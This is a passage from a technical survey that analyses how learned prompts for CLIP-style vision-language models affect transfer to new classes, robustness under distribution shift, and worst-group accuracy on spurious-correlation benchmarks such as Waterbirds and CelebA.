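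The perpendicular directions are weak evidence for this, because two random directions in the 8,192-dimensional space of the context vectors are typically nearly perpendicular, with an inner product of about 0.01 in magnitude. The second experiment is more convincing, because the two runs differed only in the directions allowed. But "spurious" here means only that something harms accuracy on ordinary test images. If a background predicted the class equally well in the training and test images, relying on it would raise test accuracy, so it would count as generalizable. Ma and colleagues' experiment is evidence of overfitting, but it doesn't identify any misleading cue that CoOp learned.

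With four training images per class on CLIP ResNet-50, CoOp averaged 58.75% accuracy on new classes, against 69.05% for the zero-shot classifier. SubPT, a method from Ma and colleagues that restricts training to the gradient directions found early on, raised the average to 62.30%. This recovers about a third of the loss, so the later directions explain only part of it. In the Caltech101 run that they plotted, new-class accuracy fell throughout training, even while base-class test accuracy was still rising. Adding a penalty that keeps class embeddings close to those of hand-written prompts brought the average to 66.91%, but that training procedure used the names of the new classes.

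Ding, Gao and colleagues (2024) give a more specific explanation in *LPT*. They argue that prompts focus on fine detail in the foreground of the base classes, such as a cat's face, and neglect overall shape and pose. Their first evidence comes from attention maps, which show the image regions a network weights most. In these maps, CoOp concentrates on a smaller area than CLIP. This is hard to interpret because CoOp doesn't change the image encoder, so attention inside that encoder must be the same as in CLIP. Any difference must come from the class texts, if the maps take them into account, or from a version of CoOp that also has prompts in the image encoder.

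Their second piece of evidence is an experiment in which they used the original CLIP to find the highest-attention regions of each training image and hid those regions. Unlike CoOp, the model had trainable prompts in both encoders. On four difficult datasets, hiding the regions raised new-class accuracy from 54.63% to 61.41% and lowered base-class accuracy by about one point. It raised new-class accuracy by only 1.75 points when two penalties that preserve CLIP's structure were already in place.

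Masking clearly helped, but this may be because any disturbance of the training images makes them harder to memorise. The experiment compared masking only with no masking. A run that hid random patches or parts of the background would have tested whether hiding foreground detail has a particular benefit. Masking could also lower worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds, even if it improves transfer to new classes, because hiding the most distinctive parts of a bird makes the water behind it a larger share of the evidence.

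### Scores of newer methods

Newer methods no longer trade new-class accuracy for base-class accuracy the way CoOp did. In the table below, MaPLe, PromptSRC and LPT train prompts in both encoders. DeCaPT combines CaPT with DePT, an earlier prompt method. Ding and colleagues class MMA and 2SFS (2025) as adapter methods. The harmonic means are recalculated from the two averages so that every row uses the same formula.

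| Method | Base classes | New classes | Harmonic mean | Scores from |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CoOp, 10 epochs | 80.82% | 69.68% | 74.84% | Zhang and colleagues |
| MaPLe | 82.28% | 75.14% | 78.55% | Ding and colleagues |
| DeCaPT | 83.99% | 75.70% | 79.63% | Zhang and colleagues |
| MMA | 83.20% | 76.80% | 79.87% | Ding and colleagues |
| PromptSRC | 84.26% | 76.10% | 79.97% | Ding and colleagues |
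| 2SFS | 85.55% | 75.48% | 80.20% | Ding and colleagues |
| LPT | 85.10% | 77.59% | 81.17% | Ding and colleagues |

Ding and colleagues report a harmonic mean of 81.02% for LPT, which matches the average of the per-dataset harmonic means. They report a lead of 0.82 points over 2SFS, but they compare LPT's figure with one of 80.20% calculated from 2SFS's overall averages. With the same formula for both, the lead is 0.97 points. The discrepancy is small, but many of the differences between recent methods are also small.

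Every method below the first row beats the zero-shot classifier's 74.22% on new classes, though only by one to three points. The averages depend heavily on a few datasets. On the new classes of EuroSAT, a dataset of satellite photographs, LPT's accuracy is 80.37%, compared with 64.05% for zero-shot CLIP. EuroSAT has just five new classes but accounts for about 44% of LPT's average gain. On Flowers102, LPT gains 0.1 points.

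### ImageNet in other styles

CoOp does better on shifted datasets than on new classes. In their first paper, Zhou and colleagues trained CoOp on 16 images for each of ImageNet's 1,000 classes and tested it on four other datasets that use the same class names. ImageNetV2 has new photographs collected in the same way as the originals. ImageNet-Sketch has sketches, and ImageNet-R has paintings, cartoons and sculptures. ImageNet-A has real photographs chosen because ordinary ImageNet classifiers get them wrong. The table gives results for CLIP ViT-B/16. The CoCoOp row comes from Zhou and colleagues' later paper.

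| | ImageNet | V2 | Sketch | A | R | Mean of the four |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zero-shot | 66.73% | 60.83% | 46.15% | 47.77% | 73.96% | 57.18% |
| Linear probe | 65.85% | 56.26% | 34.77% | 35.68% | 58.43% | 46.29% |
| CoOp, 16 vectors | 71.92% | 64.18% | 46.71% | 48.41% | 74.32% | 58.41% |
| CoOp, 4 vectors | 71.73% | 64.56% | 47.89% | 49.93% | 75.14% | 59.38% |
| CoCoOp | 71.02% | 64.07% | 48.75% | 50.63% | 76.18% | 59.91% |

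The linear probe was 0.9 points below the zero-shot classifier on ImageNet but 10.9 points below it on the shifted datasets. CoOp was better than the zero-shot classifier on all of them. CoOp and the probe both train a linear classifier on the same frozen image embeddings, so this is good evidence that producing the classifier's weights with the text encoder keeps it from using some of the directions that hurt a probe. The difference between the two methods may be smaller with more images and fewer classes, as in Waterbirds.

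With four vectors, CoOp raised accuracy by 5.0 points on ImageNet and by an average of 2.2 points on the shifted datasets, so more than half of the gain did not carry over. The drop from ImageNet to the shifted datasets grew from 9.6 points to 12.4. CoOp therefore improved robustness if the term means accuracy under shift, but not if it means a smaller drop.

The gains are also less reliable in weaker settings. With 16 context vectors, CoOp fell below the zero-shot classifier on ImageNet-R for three of the four backbones that Zhou and colleagues tested, and on ImageNet-Sketch for two. When Ma and colleagues trained 16 vectors on CLIP ResNet-50 with only four images per class, CoOp's accuracy was 31.42% on ImageNet-Sketch and 53.51% on ImageNet-R, compared with 33.32% and 56.00% for hand-written prompts. Their SubPT method raised both results above the zero-shot level.

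CLIP's robustness to such natural shifts seems to come mainly from its training data rather than from prompts. Fang, Ilharco and colleagues (2022), in *Data Determines Distributional Robustness in Contrastive Language Image Pre-training*, tested five possible causes, including the use of language in training and text prompts at test time. They found that the diversity of the training images was the main cause and that the other factors contributed little or nothing. A learned prompt can therefore preserve or lose the robustness that pre-training has already put into the embeddings, and the probe's results show how easily a classifier on those embeddings can lose it.

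The DOSCO-2k benchmark comes closer to testing a change of background. A network pre-trained on photographs of places detects the context of each image, and the test images come from contexts absent from the training set. Over its seven datasets, CLIP ViT-B/16 averaged 67.2% with hand-written prompts, 73.3% with CoOp and 72.7% with CoCoOp. Across four backbones, CoOp beat the zero-shot classifier in 27 of 28 comparisons. Zhou and colleagues trained and tested on the same classes, so much of this gain could come from learning the task rather than from handling new contexts well. Still, the results show that CoOp's classifiers didn't depend so heavily on the training contexts that they failed in new ones.

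### Visual prompts in new hospitals and at new cameras

Bahng and colleagues used a trained frame of pixels around each image as a visual prompt and tested this method on three datasets from WILDS, a benchmark of shifts that occur in practice. The task in Camelyon17 is to detect whether a tissue sample contains a tumour, with training and test samples from different hospitals. FMoW has satellite images from different regions and years, and iWildCam has animal photographs from different camera traps. The table gives accuracy on the shifted test sets for CLIP ViT-B/32.

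| | Camelyon17 | FMoW | iWildCam | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Text prompt only | 52.7% | 13.5% | 14.1% | 26.8% |
| Visual and text prompts | 89.8% | 32.9% | 51.7% | 58.1% |
| Linear probe | 84.9% | 36.3% | 66.7% | 62.6% |

Fine-tuning, which updates all of the network's weights, averaged 61.6% and scored 83.3% on Camelyon17. Visual prompts scored highest on Camelyon17 but had the lowest average of the three trained methods.

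These results give little support to Bahng and colleagues' claim that frozen weights protect against spurious correlations. The probe also keeps the encoder frozen, yet prompts beat it by 4.9 points on Camelyon17 and lost to it by 15 on iWildCam. Fine-tuning is the better comparison because it is the only method that changes the encoder. On Camelyon17, the probe beat fine-tuning by 1.6 points and prompts beat fine-tuning by 6.5, so most of the prompts' advantage there must come from something other than frozen weights.

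Results from the same experiment on three frozen image-only networks suggest that Camelyon17 is a special case. Visual prompts beat the probe by 9.7 points on one network and trailed it by 5.7 points on each of the other two.

Bahng and colleagues also report that the gap between prompts and the other methods shrank under distribution shift. The gap to fine-tuning narrowed from 8.7 points on the 12 ordinary datasets in their study to 3.5 on the shifted ones, but the gap to the probe barely changed, from 4.9 to 4.5. The shifted datasets also involve different tasks, so the change can't be attributed to the shift alone. A direct test would compare each method's accuracy on the same tumour task at familiar and unfamiliar hospitals.

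### Removing a cue and reversing it

Even a perfect result on these tests would not show how well a model classifies minority groups, where the usual link between label and cue is reversed. A sketch of a waterbird, which may have no background, is much easier to classify than a waterbird on land, whose background suggests the wrong class.

In the invented two-number example from the discussion of how prompts are learned, one step of ordinary training on the 95/5 split raised the core weight from 1.00 to 1.12 but lowered the minority margin from −0.30 to −0.42. If an image has no background, only the core part counts, and the margin is half the core weight, so it rises from 0.50 to 0.56. On a test without backgrounds, the classifier would therefore get every image right, and with more confidence than before the step, even though it gets the whole minority group wrong.

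When a shifted dataset keeps the usual link between classes and attributes such as background, average accuracy can hide a loss on the minority of images that break the link. For example, if 95% of the test images have the typical background, a one-point gain on them offsets a 19-point loss on the rest.

ImageNet-A is a partial exception, since misleading backgrounds may be one reason ordinary classifiers fail on its photographs. CoOp's small gain there, compared with the probe's loss of 12 points, is the most encouraging of these results for prompts. But the images were chosen for being hard, whatever the cause, and the dataset doesn't label misleading cues, so a higher score could come from better recognition of unusual poses or partly hidden objects.

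Base-to-new tests have the opposite weakness, because relying on the background can help a prompt pass them. For example, a prompt trained on half the species in a bird dataset might come to mean roughly "a photo of the habitat of a". If the remaining species also appear in their normal habitats, this prompt will transfer well to their names and may even be more accurate on them than a hand-written prompt. It would still misclassify a gull on a forest path as a landbird.

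## Group benchmarks: learned prompts against hand-written prompts, probes and adapters

Training a soft prompt in the ordinary way usually raises worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds, changes it little on MetaShift, and lowers it drastically on CelebA. Linear probes on CLIP ViT-L/14 show the same pattern. Small adapters do somewhat better, but with ordinary training they also score well below the zero-shot classifier on CelebA.

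The table gives worst-group accuracy on CLIP ViT-L/14. The scores come from several papers, whose results disagree in places. Jiang et al. and Zhu et al. both trained CoOp prompts as a baseline for their own methods. Phan, Wilson and Lei did the same on Waterbirds in *Controllable Prompt Tuning For Balancing Group Distributional Robustness* (2024), using a version of ViT-L/14 that takes larger images. Many of the probe and adapter figures come originally from Zhang and Ré's *Contrastive Adapters for Foundation Model Group Robustness* (2022).

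| Method | Waterbirds | CelebA | MetaShift | Scores from |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zero-shot | 43.2% | 82.9% | 90.8% | Jiang and colleagues |
| Zero-shot | 25.7% | 62.1% | – | Zhang and Ré |
| Zero-shot, 336-pixel images | 34.0% | – | – | Phan and colleagues |
| CoOp | 58.4% | 23.9% | 90.8% | Jiang and colleagues |
| CoOp | 74.0% | 26.7% | 91.9% | Zhu and colleagues |
| CoOp, 336-pixel images | 84.3% | – | – | Phan and colleagues |
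| Linear probe | 65.9% | 28.3% | 87.9% | Jiang and colleagues |
| Linear probe | 65.9% | 28.3% | 84.6% | Zhu and colleagues |
| Adapter | 78.4% | 36.7% | – | Zhang and Ré |
| Adapter | 79.3% | 54.4% | 90.6% | Zhu and colleagues |

On CelebA, the two CoOp scores and the probe's score are close together. If blond men are the worst group, 23.9% is 43 of their 180 test images and 28.3% is 51, so Jiang and colleagues' prompt and the probe differ by eight images. The two adapters differ more, perhaps because Zhu and colleagues' version transforms the class texts as well as the images and starts from the zero-shot classifier. On MetaShift, the trained methods range from 84.6% to 91.9%, a difference of about five images of outdoor cats.

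### Prompts on six backbones

Jiang and colleagues also trained CoOp on three smaller CLIP models and on BLIP and ALIGN, two other models that learned from image-text pairs. This table shows worst-group accuracy before and after CoOp training.

| Backbone | Waterbirds, zero-shot | Waterbirds, CoOp | CelebA, zero-shot | CelebA, CoOp | MetaShift, zero-shot | MetaShift, CoOp |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
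| CLIP ViT-L/14 | 43.2% | 58.4% | 82.9% | 23.9% | 90.8% | 90.8% |
| CLIP ViT-B/32 | 45.5% | 40.3% | 78.1% | 32.2% | 84.6% | 81.5% |
| CLIP ResNet-101 | 45.9% | 54.7% | 69.6% | 28.9% | 89.0% | 83.1% |
| CLIP ResNet-50 | 40.0% | 49.1% | 62.7% | 32.2% | 84.6% | 83.1% |
| BLIP | 15.1% | 45.5% | 64.5% | 28.9% | 90.1% | 87.7% |
| ALIGN | 53.7% | 26.3% | 75.9% | 22.2% | 89.2% | 81.5% |

On CelebA, all six CoOp prompts raised average accuracy, by 9 to 22 points, but lowered worst-group accuracy by 30 to 59 points.

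On Waterbirds, CoOp helped on four backbones and hurt on two. BLIP had the lowest zero-shot score and gained the most, while ALIGN had the highest and lost the most. Even if the score after training had nothing to do with the score before it, the lowest starters would tend to gain and the highest would tend to lose. With six backbones, that simpler explanation fits at least as well as the idea that training repairs bad classifiers and damages good ones.

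Worst-group accuracy after training is low on both datasets, between 22% and 32% on CelebA and between 26% and 58% on Waterbirds. Much of the contrast between the datasets therefore comes from the zero-shot classifier, which was good on CelebA and poor on Waterbirds. A learned prompt can improve on the zero-shot classifier on Waterbirds and still misclassify half of the worst group.

### Why CelebA loses so much

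CLIP's good initial performance on CelebA fits the finding in *Mitigating Spurious Correlations in Multi-modal Models during Fine-tuning* (Yang, Nushi and colleagues, 2023) that models had not learned the link between gender and hair colour from contrastive pre-training on images and texts. They then learn that link from the labelled training set.

The zero-shot classifier also makes different kinds of mistakes from the trained ones. On ViT-L/14, Jiang and colleagues report an average zero-shot accuracy of 85.8%, or about 2,835 errors on the 19,962 test images. Accuracy is at least 82.9% in every group, so at most 455 of these errors can be on blond people. At least 2,380 must be people with other hair colours whom the classifier labelled blond. CoOp cuts the total to about 1,120 errors, but it misclassifies 137 blond men, compared with at most 31 for the zero-shot classifier.

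Part of this change is unrelated to gender. Only 15% of the training images show blond people, so a classifier that labels too many people blond can reduce its average loss by predicting "blond" less often, which lowers accuracy on both blond men and blond women. A classifier that also uses gender will require much stronger evidence to label a man blond than a woman, because non-blond men outnumber blond men in the training set by 48 to 1, compared with about 3 to 1 for women.

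An idealised calculation separates the effect of predicting blond less often overall from the effect of using gender. Suppose that the evidence about hair colour is a single number, that it has a bell-shaped distribution with the same spread in each class, and that a threshold halfway between the classes is right 91% of the time in every group. Moving the threshold to maximise average accuracy, without using gender, lowers accuracy on blond people to 76%. Using the best threshold for each gender lowers accuracy on blond men to 46%. In this model, predicting blond less often overall therefore lowers accuracy on blond men by 15 points, and using gender lowers it by another 30. Their accuracy with the real prompts is lower still, at 24% to 27% on ViT-L/14, perhaps because blond hair is harder to recognise on men.

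This is a model, not a measurement. Worst-group accuracy alone can't distinguish a classifier that relies on gender from one that has become less likely to label anyone blond. Accuracy on blond women would be a simple check, since it falls when the classifier predicts blond less often for everyone but changes much less when the classifier relies on gender.

Averages of two classifiers offer some support for the idea that zero-shot and trained classifiers err in opposite directions. Zhang and Ré tested WiSE-FT, which here combines the weights of the zero-shot classifier with those of a trained probe:

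$$w = (1-\alpha)\,w_{\text{zero-shot}} + \alpha\, w_{\text{probe}}$$

The weight α, which sets the mix of the zero-shot classifier and the probe, was chosen from 11 values between 0 and 1 by worst-group accuracy on the validation set. On CelebA with CLIP ResNet-50, the zero-shot classifier had a worst-group accuracy of 74.0% and the probe 11.9%, but their combination reached 85.6%. With ViT-L/14, the zero-shot classifier had 62.1%, the probe 28.3% and the combination 80.0%. A combination can beat both classifiers when one labels too many people blond and the other too few. On Waterbirds with ViT-L/14, the combination did no better than the probe alone.

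A likely reason Waterbirds is different is that labelled examples show directly that the class includes gulls and albatrosses, while the zero-shot classifier has only the word "waterbird" to go on. Waterbirds also has far fewer training images than CelebA, which gives training less opportunity to exploit the correlation fully. Base rates don't explain the difference, since they are just as lopsided in Waterbirds. Among its training images with a land background, landbirds outnumber waterbirds by 62 to 1.

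Training is much less risky when the groups are balanced. Zhang and Ré also used Living-17, whose 17 animal classes each combine several narrower ones (apes, for example, include gibbons and gorillas). Its training groups have between 1,009 and 1,076 images. With ResNet-50, worst-group accuracy was 6.0% for the zero-shot classifier, 53.3% for a linear probe and 70.7% for an adapter. Labelled images evidently help the worst group a great deal when they don't contain a misleading correlation.

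### The probe scores come from one experiment

Jiang and colleagues and Zhu and colleagues both report the same probe scores on Waterbirds and CelebA that Zhang and Ré published in 2022. On ViT-L/14, worst-group accuracy is 65.9% on Waterbirds and 28.3% on CelebA, and average accuracy is 97.6% and 94.7%. Jiang and colleagues' ResNet-50 probe scores also match Zhang and Ré's. Zhang and Ré trained with a learning rate of 0.001, whereas Zhu and colleagues describe using a rate of 0.0002 and starting from the zero-shot weights. Separate experiments with different settings would be unlikely to agree to a tenth of a point on every figure, so the later papers almost certainly copied the scores, and the three sets of results should count as one experiment. The MetaShift scores are different, because Zhang and Ré didn't use that dataset.

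Jiang and colleagues mark the probe as using no group labels, even for validation. But according to the appendix of *Contrastive Adapters for Foundation Model Group Robustness*, Zhang and Ré chose each method's checkpoint and settings by worst-group accuracy on the validation set, which requires group labels. If Jiang and colleagues copied the probe's scores from that paper, the probe had an advantage over their CoOp prompts, which their table also lists as using no group labels.

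Second, Jiang and colleagues' table probably mixes two kinds of average accuracy for Waterbirds. For the zero-shot ViT-B/32, they report a worst-group accuracy of 45.5% and an average of 69.7%, while Zhang and Ré report 47.0% and 88.8%. The worst-group accuracies are close, but the averages differ by 19 points, which could happen if one average is plain and the other weighted. CoOp's 90.8% on ViT-L/14 is therefore probably a plain average, whereas the probe's 97.6% is weighted. The difference of almost seven points between them is weak evidence of which classifier is better.

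The result for the ResNet-50 probe is especially doubtful. Its worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds is 7.9% and its weighted average is 93.5%, close to the background-only rule's 0% and 95.0%. One possible cause is incomplete training. The appendix of *Contrastive Adapters for Foundation Model Group Robustness* lists a learning rate of 0.001 for the probe on all nine datasets, the highest of the three values tried. Because the best value was always at the top of the range, an even higher one may well have been better. A probe that starts from scratch and learns slowly could pick up the strong background signal long before the finer differences between birds.

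*Calibrating Multi-modal Representations* (You, Min and colleagues, 2024) provides a rough check on the prompt and probe scores. It reports results for ordinary training of CLIP, apparently of the image encoder's final projection layer. On the ViT backbone, worst-group accuracy was 57.9% on Waterbirds, 23.3% on CelebA and 89.2% on MetaShift, similar to the scores of prompts and probes. On ResNet-50, it was 45.6%, 52.8% and 73.9%, far above the probe's 7.9%, 11.9% and 23.1%. The two methods train different parts of the model, so their scores need not match, but the ResNet-50 probe's scores are clearly the outliers.

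The probe's MetaShift score of 23.1% is the most doubtful of the three, and it comes from Jiang and colleagues' own work. On the same backbone and dataset, the zero-shot classifier scored 84.6% and CoOp 83.1%. The correlation in this version of MetaShift is also weak. The probe's average accuracy was 71.6%, and a rule that used only the indoor or outdoor setting would score about the same on the test set (618 of 874 images, or 70.7%). Either the entry is an error or the probe had barely learned to tell cats from dogs. CoOp's large lead over the probe on ResNet-50 is therefore poor evidence that prompts are more robust than probes.

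Some other entries in Jiang and colleagues' tables look like copying errors:

- ALIGN trained with GroupDRO has the same worst-group accuracy, average and gap on MetaShift as on Waterbirds (66.5%, 76.4% and 9.9 points).
- Orth-Proj, a method that edits the text embeddings, has the same three figures for CelebA on ResNet-50 as for Waterbirds on ViT-L/14 (61.4%, 86.4% and 25 points).
- The figures for Orth-Proj on MetaShift with ResNet-50 repeat those of another method, DPS+RNS (84.6%, 90.3% and 5.7 points).

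None of these affects the comparison of CoOp with the zero-shot classifier.

### Why CoOp's score on Waterbirds ranges from 58% to 84%

The three CoOp scores for Waterbirds on ViT-L/14 are 58.4%, 74.0% and 84.3%. Sampling noise can't explain these differences, because the smallest groups in the test set have 642 images each, which gives a standard error of at most two points. The experiments used the same method and training data but differed in at least four settings.

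Image size seems to matter little. Phan and colleagues used images of 336 by 336 pixels, and Jiang and colleagues used 224 by 224. Ordinary adapters scored 78.4% at the smaller size in Zhang and Ré's experiments and 76.1% at the larger size in Phan and colleagues' table. If larger images raised a prompt's score by 10 or 20 points, they should also have raised the score of an adapter that uses the same embeddings.

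The number of context vectors is not a convincing explanation either. Jiang and colleagues used six on Waterbirds, and Phan and colleagues used 16. More vectors give training more freedom, including more freedom to use the background. In Zhou and colleagues' tests on shifted versions of ImageNet, 16 vectors were slightly worse than four.

The prompt's initialisation could matter more. Jiang and colleagues started from random vectors, whereas Zhu and colleagues initialised CoOp from the hand-written prompt. Zhou and colleagues had found that this choice made no difference, but they measured average accuracy. A random prompt lacks the zero-shot classifier's decision boundary, so training has to find a new one from images whose labels match the background 95% of the time.

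Checkpoint selection is probably at least as important. Zhu and colleagues chose checkpoints by worst-group accuracy, as did Phan and colleagues in their main experiments, whereas Jiang and colleagues list CoOp as using no group labels for validation. If accuracy on waterbirds on land rises and falls during training, choosing the best checkpoint can add many points, and the evenly split Waterbirds validation set makes that checkpoint easy to find.

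The ResNet-50 result may reflect such selection. In Phan and colleagues' table, ordinary prompt training raised worst-group accuracy from 44.9% to 64.6% but lowered average accuracy from 90.8% to 85.7%. Training that minimises the average loss should not normally lower average accuracy. It could do so if validation selected an unusual checkpoint for its worst-group accuracy, although the two averages may also have been calculated differently. In any case, the three experiments differ in several settings, so comparing them can't show how much each setting contributes.

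Other ways of training CLIP on Waterbirds are just as sensitive to the details. Phan and colleagues report two results, apparently taken from Yang, Nushi and colleagues, for training the same 786,432 weights at the end of the image encoder. Ordinary training reached 58.1% accuracy on the worst group, while "Fine-tuned CLIP" reached 89.7%. The latter presumably used Yang, Nushi and colleagues' procedure, which trains with CLIP's own contrastive loss on images paired with texts such as "a photo of a waterbird", using 80 templates. If so, comparing images with class texts during training may help the worst group, even when the loss uses no group labels.

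When researchers chose checkpoints by worst-group accuracy, CoOp scored 74.0% and 84.3% on Waterbirds, compared with 65.9% for the probe. It did about as well as ordinary adapters, which scored between 76% and 79%. Only Jiang and colleagues' prompt scored below the probe, and its checkpoint was probably chosen by a less favourable criterion. These results are modest evidence that passing the classifier through the text encoder limits reliance on the background. The same constraint did not help on CelebA, where prompts did no better than the probe and worse than adapters.

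### Hand-written prompts as a moving baseline

Zero-shot accuracy also depends on choices, mainly the wording of the prompt. For Waterbirds, *Contrastive Adapters for Foundation Model Group Robustness* lists the template "This is a picture of a [class_name]." Zhang and Ré chose it from several by worst-group accuracy on the validation set, so even their "zero-shot" classifier used group labels. Trying several templates evidently doesn't guarantee a good one, since this classifier scored only 25.7% on ViT-L/14, compared with Jiang and colleagues' 43.2%.

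The CelebA results are stranger. Zhang and Ré report a worst-group accuracy of 74.0% on ResNet-50 and 62.1% on ViT-L/14, while Jiang and colleagues report 62.7% and 82.9%, lower on the first backbone but higher on the second. Zhang and Ré used the prompt "A photo of a celebrity with blond hair." for the blond class. Differences in wording are the most likely cause, though image processing may contribute. If wording is the cause, a prompt that suits one backbone can be a poor choice for another.

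These differences also make it hard to say whether larger models are more robust. In Zhang and Ré's results, ViT-L/14 is the worst of five CLIP models on Waterbirds and is below ResNet-50 on CelebA. In Jiang and colleagues' results, ViT-L/14 is slightly better than ResNet-50 on Waterbirds and 20 points better on CelebA. Sarridis and colleagues concluded in 2026 that scaling up vision-language models is not enough to mitigate bias.

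On ViT-L/14, CoOp beats the zero-shot baseline on Waterbirds and does worse on CelebA, regardless of which baseline score is used. CoOp's lowest Waterbirds score, 58.4%, is above the highest zero-shot score of 43.2%. Its highest CelebA score, 26.7%, is 35 points below the lowest zero-shot score of 62.1%. The size of the effect is much less certain. On Waterbirds, the gain could be from 15 to 59 points, depending on which two scores one compares.

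### Naming the background

A hand-written prompt can also mention the spurious attribute. Instead of one text per class, one writes a text for each group, such as "a waterbird on a land background", and gives the image the class of the nearest text. There is a simple reason to expect this to help. Suppose the text embedding for class *c* and background *b* were a sum of two parts, $w_{c,b} = u_c + v_b$. The best score for class *c* would then be

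$$\max_b\,(u_c + v_b)\cdot z = u_c\cdot z + \max_b\, v_b\cdot z$$

The last term is the same for every class, so it cancels in the comparison and naming the background has no effect. But a real text encoder may not simply add the class and background parts. The class part may also encode a background if the word "waterbird" suggests water, and then the term $u_c \cdot z$ still favours the wrong class.

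Zhang and Ré's results are as mixed as this suggests:

| Backbone | Dataset | Class only | Class and group |
|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP ResNet-50 | Waterbirds | 36.6% | 55.9% |
| CLIP ResNet-50 | CelebA | 74.0% | 70.8% |
| CLIP ViT-L/14 | Waterbirds | 25.7% | 27.4% |
| CLIP ViT-L/14 | CelebA | 62.1% | 72.4% |

Naming the group in the prompt raised worst-group accuracy by 19 points in one case, 10 in another and under two in a third, but lowered it by three in the fourth. It also requires knowing in advance which attribute is misleading.

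### Removing a direction from the text embeddings

Orth-Proj and Orth-Cali use the same knowledge differently. Both change the class embeddings without training on labelled images. Orth-Proj uses texts about the spurious attribute, such as descriptions of land and water, to find the directions in which the attribute varies. It then removes those directions from the class embeddings. For a single direction *b* of length one, each class embedding becomes

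$$w_k' = w_k - (w_k\cdot b)\,b$$

With two classes and $a = w_1 - w_0$, the new score is

$$a'\cdot z = a\cdot z - (a\cdot b)(b\cdot z) = a\cdot\big(z - (b\cdot z)\,b\big)$$

Editing the texts is therefore equivalent to deleting the direction *b* from every image embedding, as long as the class embeddings aren't rescaled afterwards. The classifier can't use any information along *b*, even if it is useful, but it can still use background information that lies in other directions. Orth-Cali adds a calibration step that brings texts with the same class but different attributes closer together.

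On ViT-L/14, Jiang and colleagues report these worst-group accuracies:

| | Waterbirds | CelebA | MetaShift |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zero-shot | 43.2% | 82.9% | 90.8% |
| Orth-Proj | 61.4% | 71.1% | 92.1% |
| Orth-Cali | 68.8% | 76.1% | 91.6% |
| CoOp | 58.4% | 23.9% | 90.8% |

Orth-Cali beat the same paper's CoOp prompt on all three datasets, although its lead on MetaShift is smaller than one cat image. On Waterbirds it was below the 74.0% and 84.3% that other researchers got from CoOp, so labelled images can still help there. On CelebA it was 50 points above any of the CoOp prompts but seven below the zero-shot classifier, perhaps because the texts about men and women share a direction with the texts about hair, so removing one damages the other. On ResNet-50, Orth-Cali raised accuracy from 40.0% to 74.0% on Waterbirds and from 62.7% to 82.2% on CelebA, but lowered it by about three points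 on MetaShift.

Someone who can name the spurious attribute can use these methods to improve a hand-written prompt with little effort. A fair evaluation should therefore compare a learned prompt with the edited hand-written prompt as well as the original.

### Contrastive adapters

Zhang and Ré's method trains the same kind of small adapter with a different loss. The usual loss only rewards moving each image embedding towards the text embedding of its class. They observed that training this way could still leave groups of the same class far apart in embedding space, and that this separation was associated with poor worst-group accuracy.

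A contrastive adapter therefore also compares images with one another. The method first predicts the class of each training image without using its label, then picks out the wrongly predicted images. Training pulls each of these towards correctly predicted images of the same class and pushes it away from very similar images of other classes. For a second loss, which uses the class texts, the method repeats the wrongly predicted images until each class has equal numbers of wrongly and correctly predicted images. Training uses no group labels, though Zhang and Ré again used them for validation.

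Worst-group accuracy with ViT-L/14 was 86.9% on Waterbirds and 84.6% on CelebA. With ResNet-50, it was 83.7% on Waterbirds and 90.0% on CelebA. The backbone stays frozen, so its embeddings must already have contained enough information to classify the minority groups much better than ordinary training did.

Training with only one of the two changes shows that the datasets have different problems. The figures are for ResNet-50.

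| Adapter training | Waterbirds | CelebA |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 60.8% | 36.1% |
| Resampling only | 56.3% | 84.5% |
| Contrastive loss only | 75.2% | 51.4% |
| Both | 83.7% | 90.0% |

On CelebA, resampling alone recovered most of the lost accuracy, so much of the damage from ordinary training seems to come from the group proportions in the training data. This agrees with the idealised calculation, in which accuracy on rare groups falls because the classifier learns to require more evidence for them. On Waterbirds, resampling alone did not help, and the adapter brought the two kinds of waterbird together only when trained with the contrastive loss.

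With a ResNet-50 backbone, You et al. report 69.9% on Waterbirds and 64.0% on CelebA for contrastive adapters, 14 and 26 percentage points below the original figures. Their ViT scores are closer to the originals, at 86.1% and 76.1%. The method has several settings, including how many similar and dissimilar images to compare, and some of its advantage may depend on tuning them well.

### Prompt methods without group scores

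These group comparisons test CoOp but not KgCoOp, CoCoOp or MaPLe, and those methods' better scores on new classes don't show how accurate they are on minority groups. The closest evidence for KgCoOp, which keeps the prompt close to the hand-written one, is the WiSE-FT results, although these are for probes, not prompts. They suggest that staying near the zero-shot classifier would help on CelebA but might limit the prompt's gains on Waterbirds.

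The closest evidence on prompts in the image encoder comes from a network other than CLIP. Phan and colleagues inserted 10 trainable vectors at each layer of a frozen Vision Transformer, ViT-B/16, and trained them in the ordinary way along with a classifier. Worst-group accuracy was 64.4% on Waterbirds and 58.3% on CelebA, compared with 70.0% and 45.0% for a fully fine-tuned ResNet-50. Prompt training updated about 94,000 parameters, and full fine-tuning updated 23 million, but the prompted network had higher worst-group accuracy only on CelebA. The two networks also differ in architecture, so even that gain may not come from the prompts.

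## Training prompts with known group labels

CoOp's worst-group accuracy on CelebA could be low because the frozen text encoder can't produce a classifier that works for blond men, or because it can but ordinary training leads to a different classifier. Researchers can test which explanation is right by keeping the prompt and the encoders and changing only the loss. When the loss uses group labels, worst-group accuracy rises from about 24% to 89%, so the low accuracy is mostly due to ordinary training.

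### The GroupDRO loss

GroupDRO (group distributionally robust optimization) replaces the average loss over all training images with the average loss of the worst group:

$$\min_\theta\ \max_g\ \frac{1}{n_g}\sum_{i\in g} \ell(\theta; x_i, y_i)$$

Here $n_g$ is the number of training images in group *g*, and θ denotes the trainable parameters, which in CoOp are the context vectors. Group size no longer matters, so if the 56 waterbirds on land have a higher average loss than the 3,498 landbirds on land, they alone determine the value of the objective.

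Training on only the worst group at each step can be unstable, so Sagawa and colleagues keep a weight $q_g$ for every group and change the weights gradually. After each batch, the algorithm multiplies $q_g$ by $e^{\eta_q \ell_g}$, where $\ell_g$ is the group's current loss and $\eta_q$ is a step size, and rescales the weights to sum to one. The gradient step for θ then weights each group's loss by $q_g$, so a group whose loss stays high gains increasing influence. Training requires a group label for every image, but the finished classifier takes only the image as input.

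In the invented two-number example, one step of ordinary training lowered the minority margin from −0.30 to −0.42. If all the weight is on the minority group instead, one step raises its margin to +0.42 and lowers the majority margin from 1.30 to 0.87, so both groups are classified correctly.

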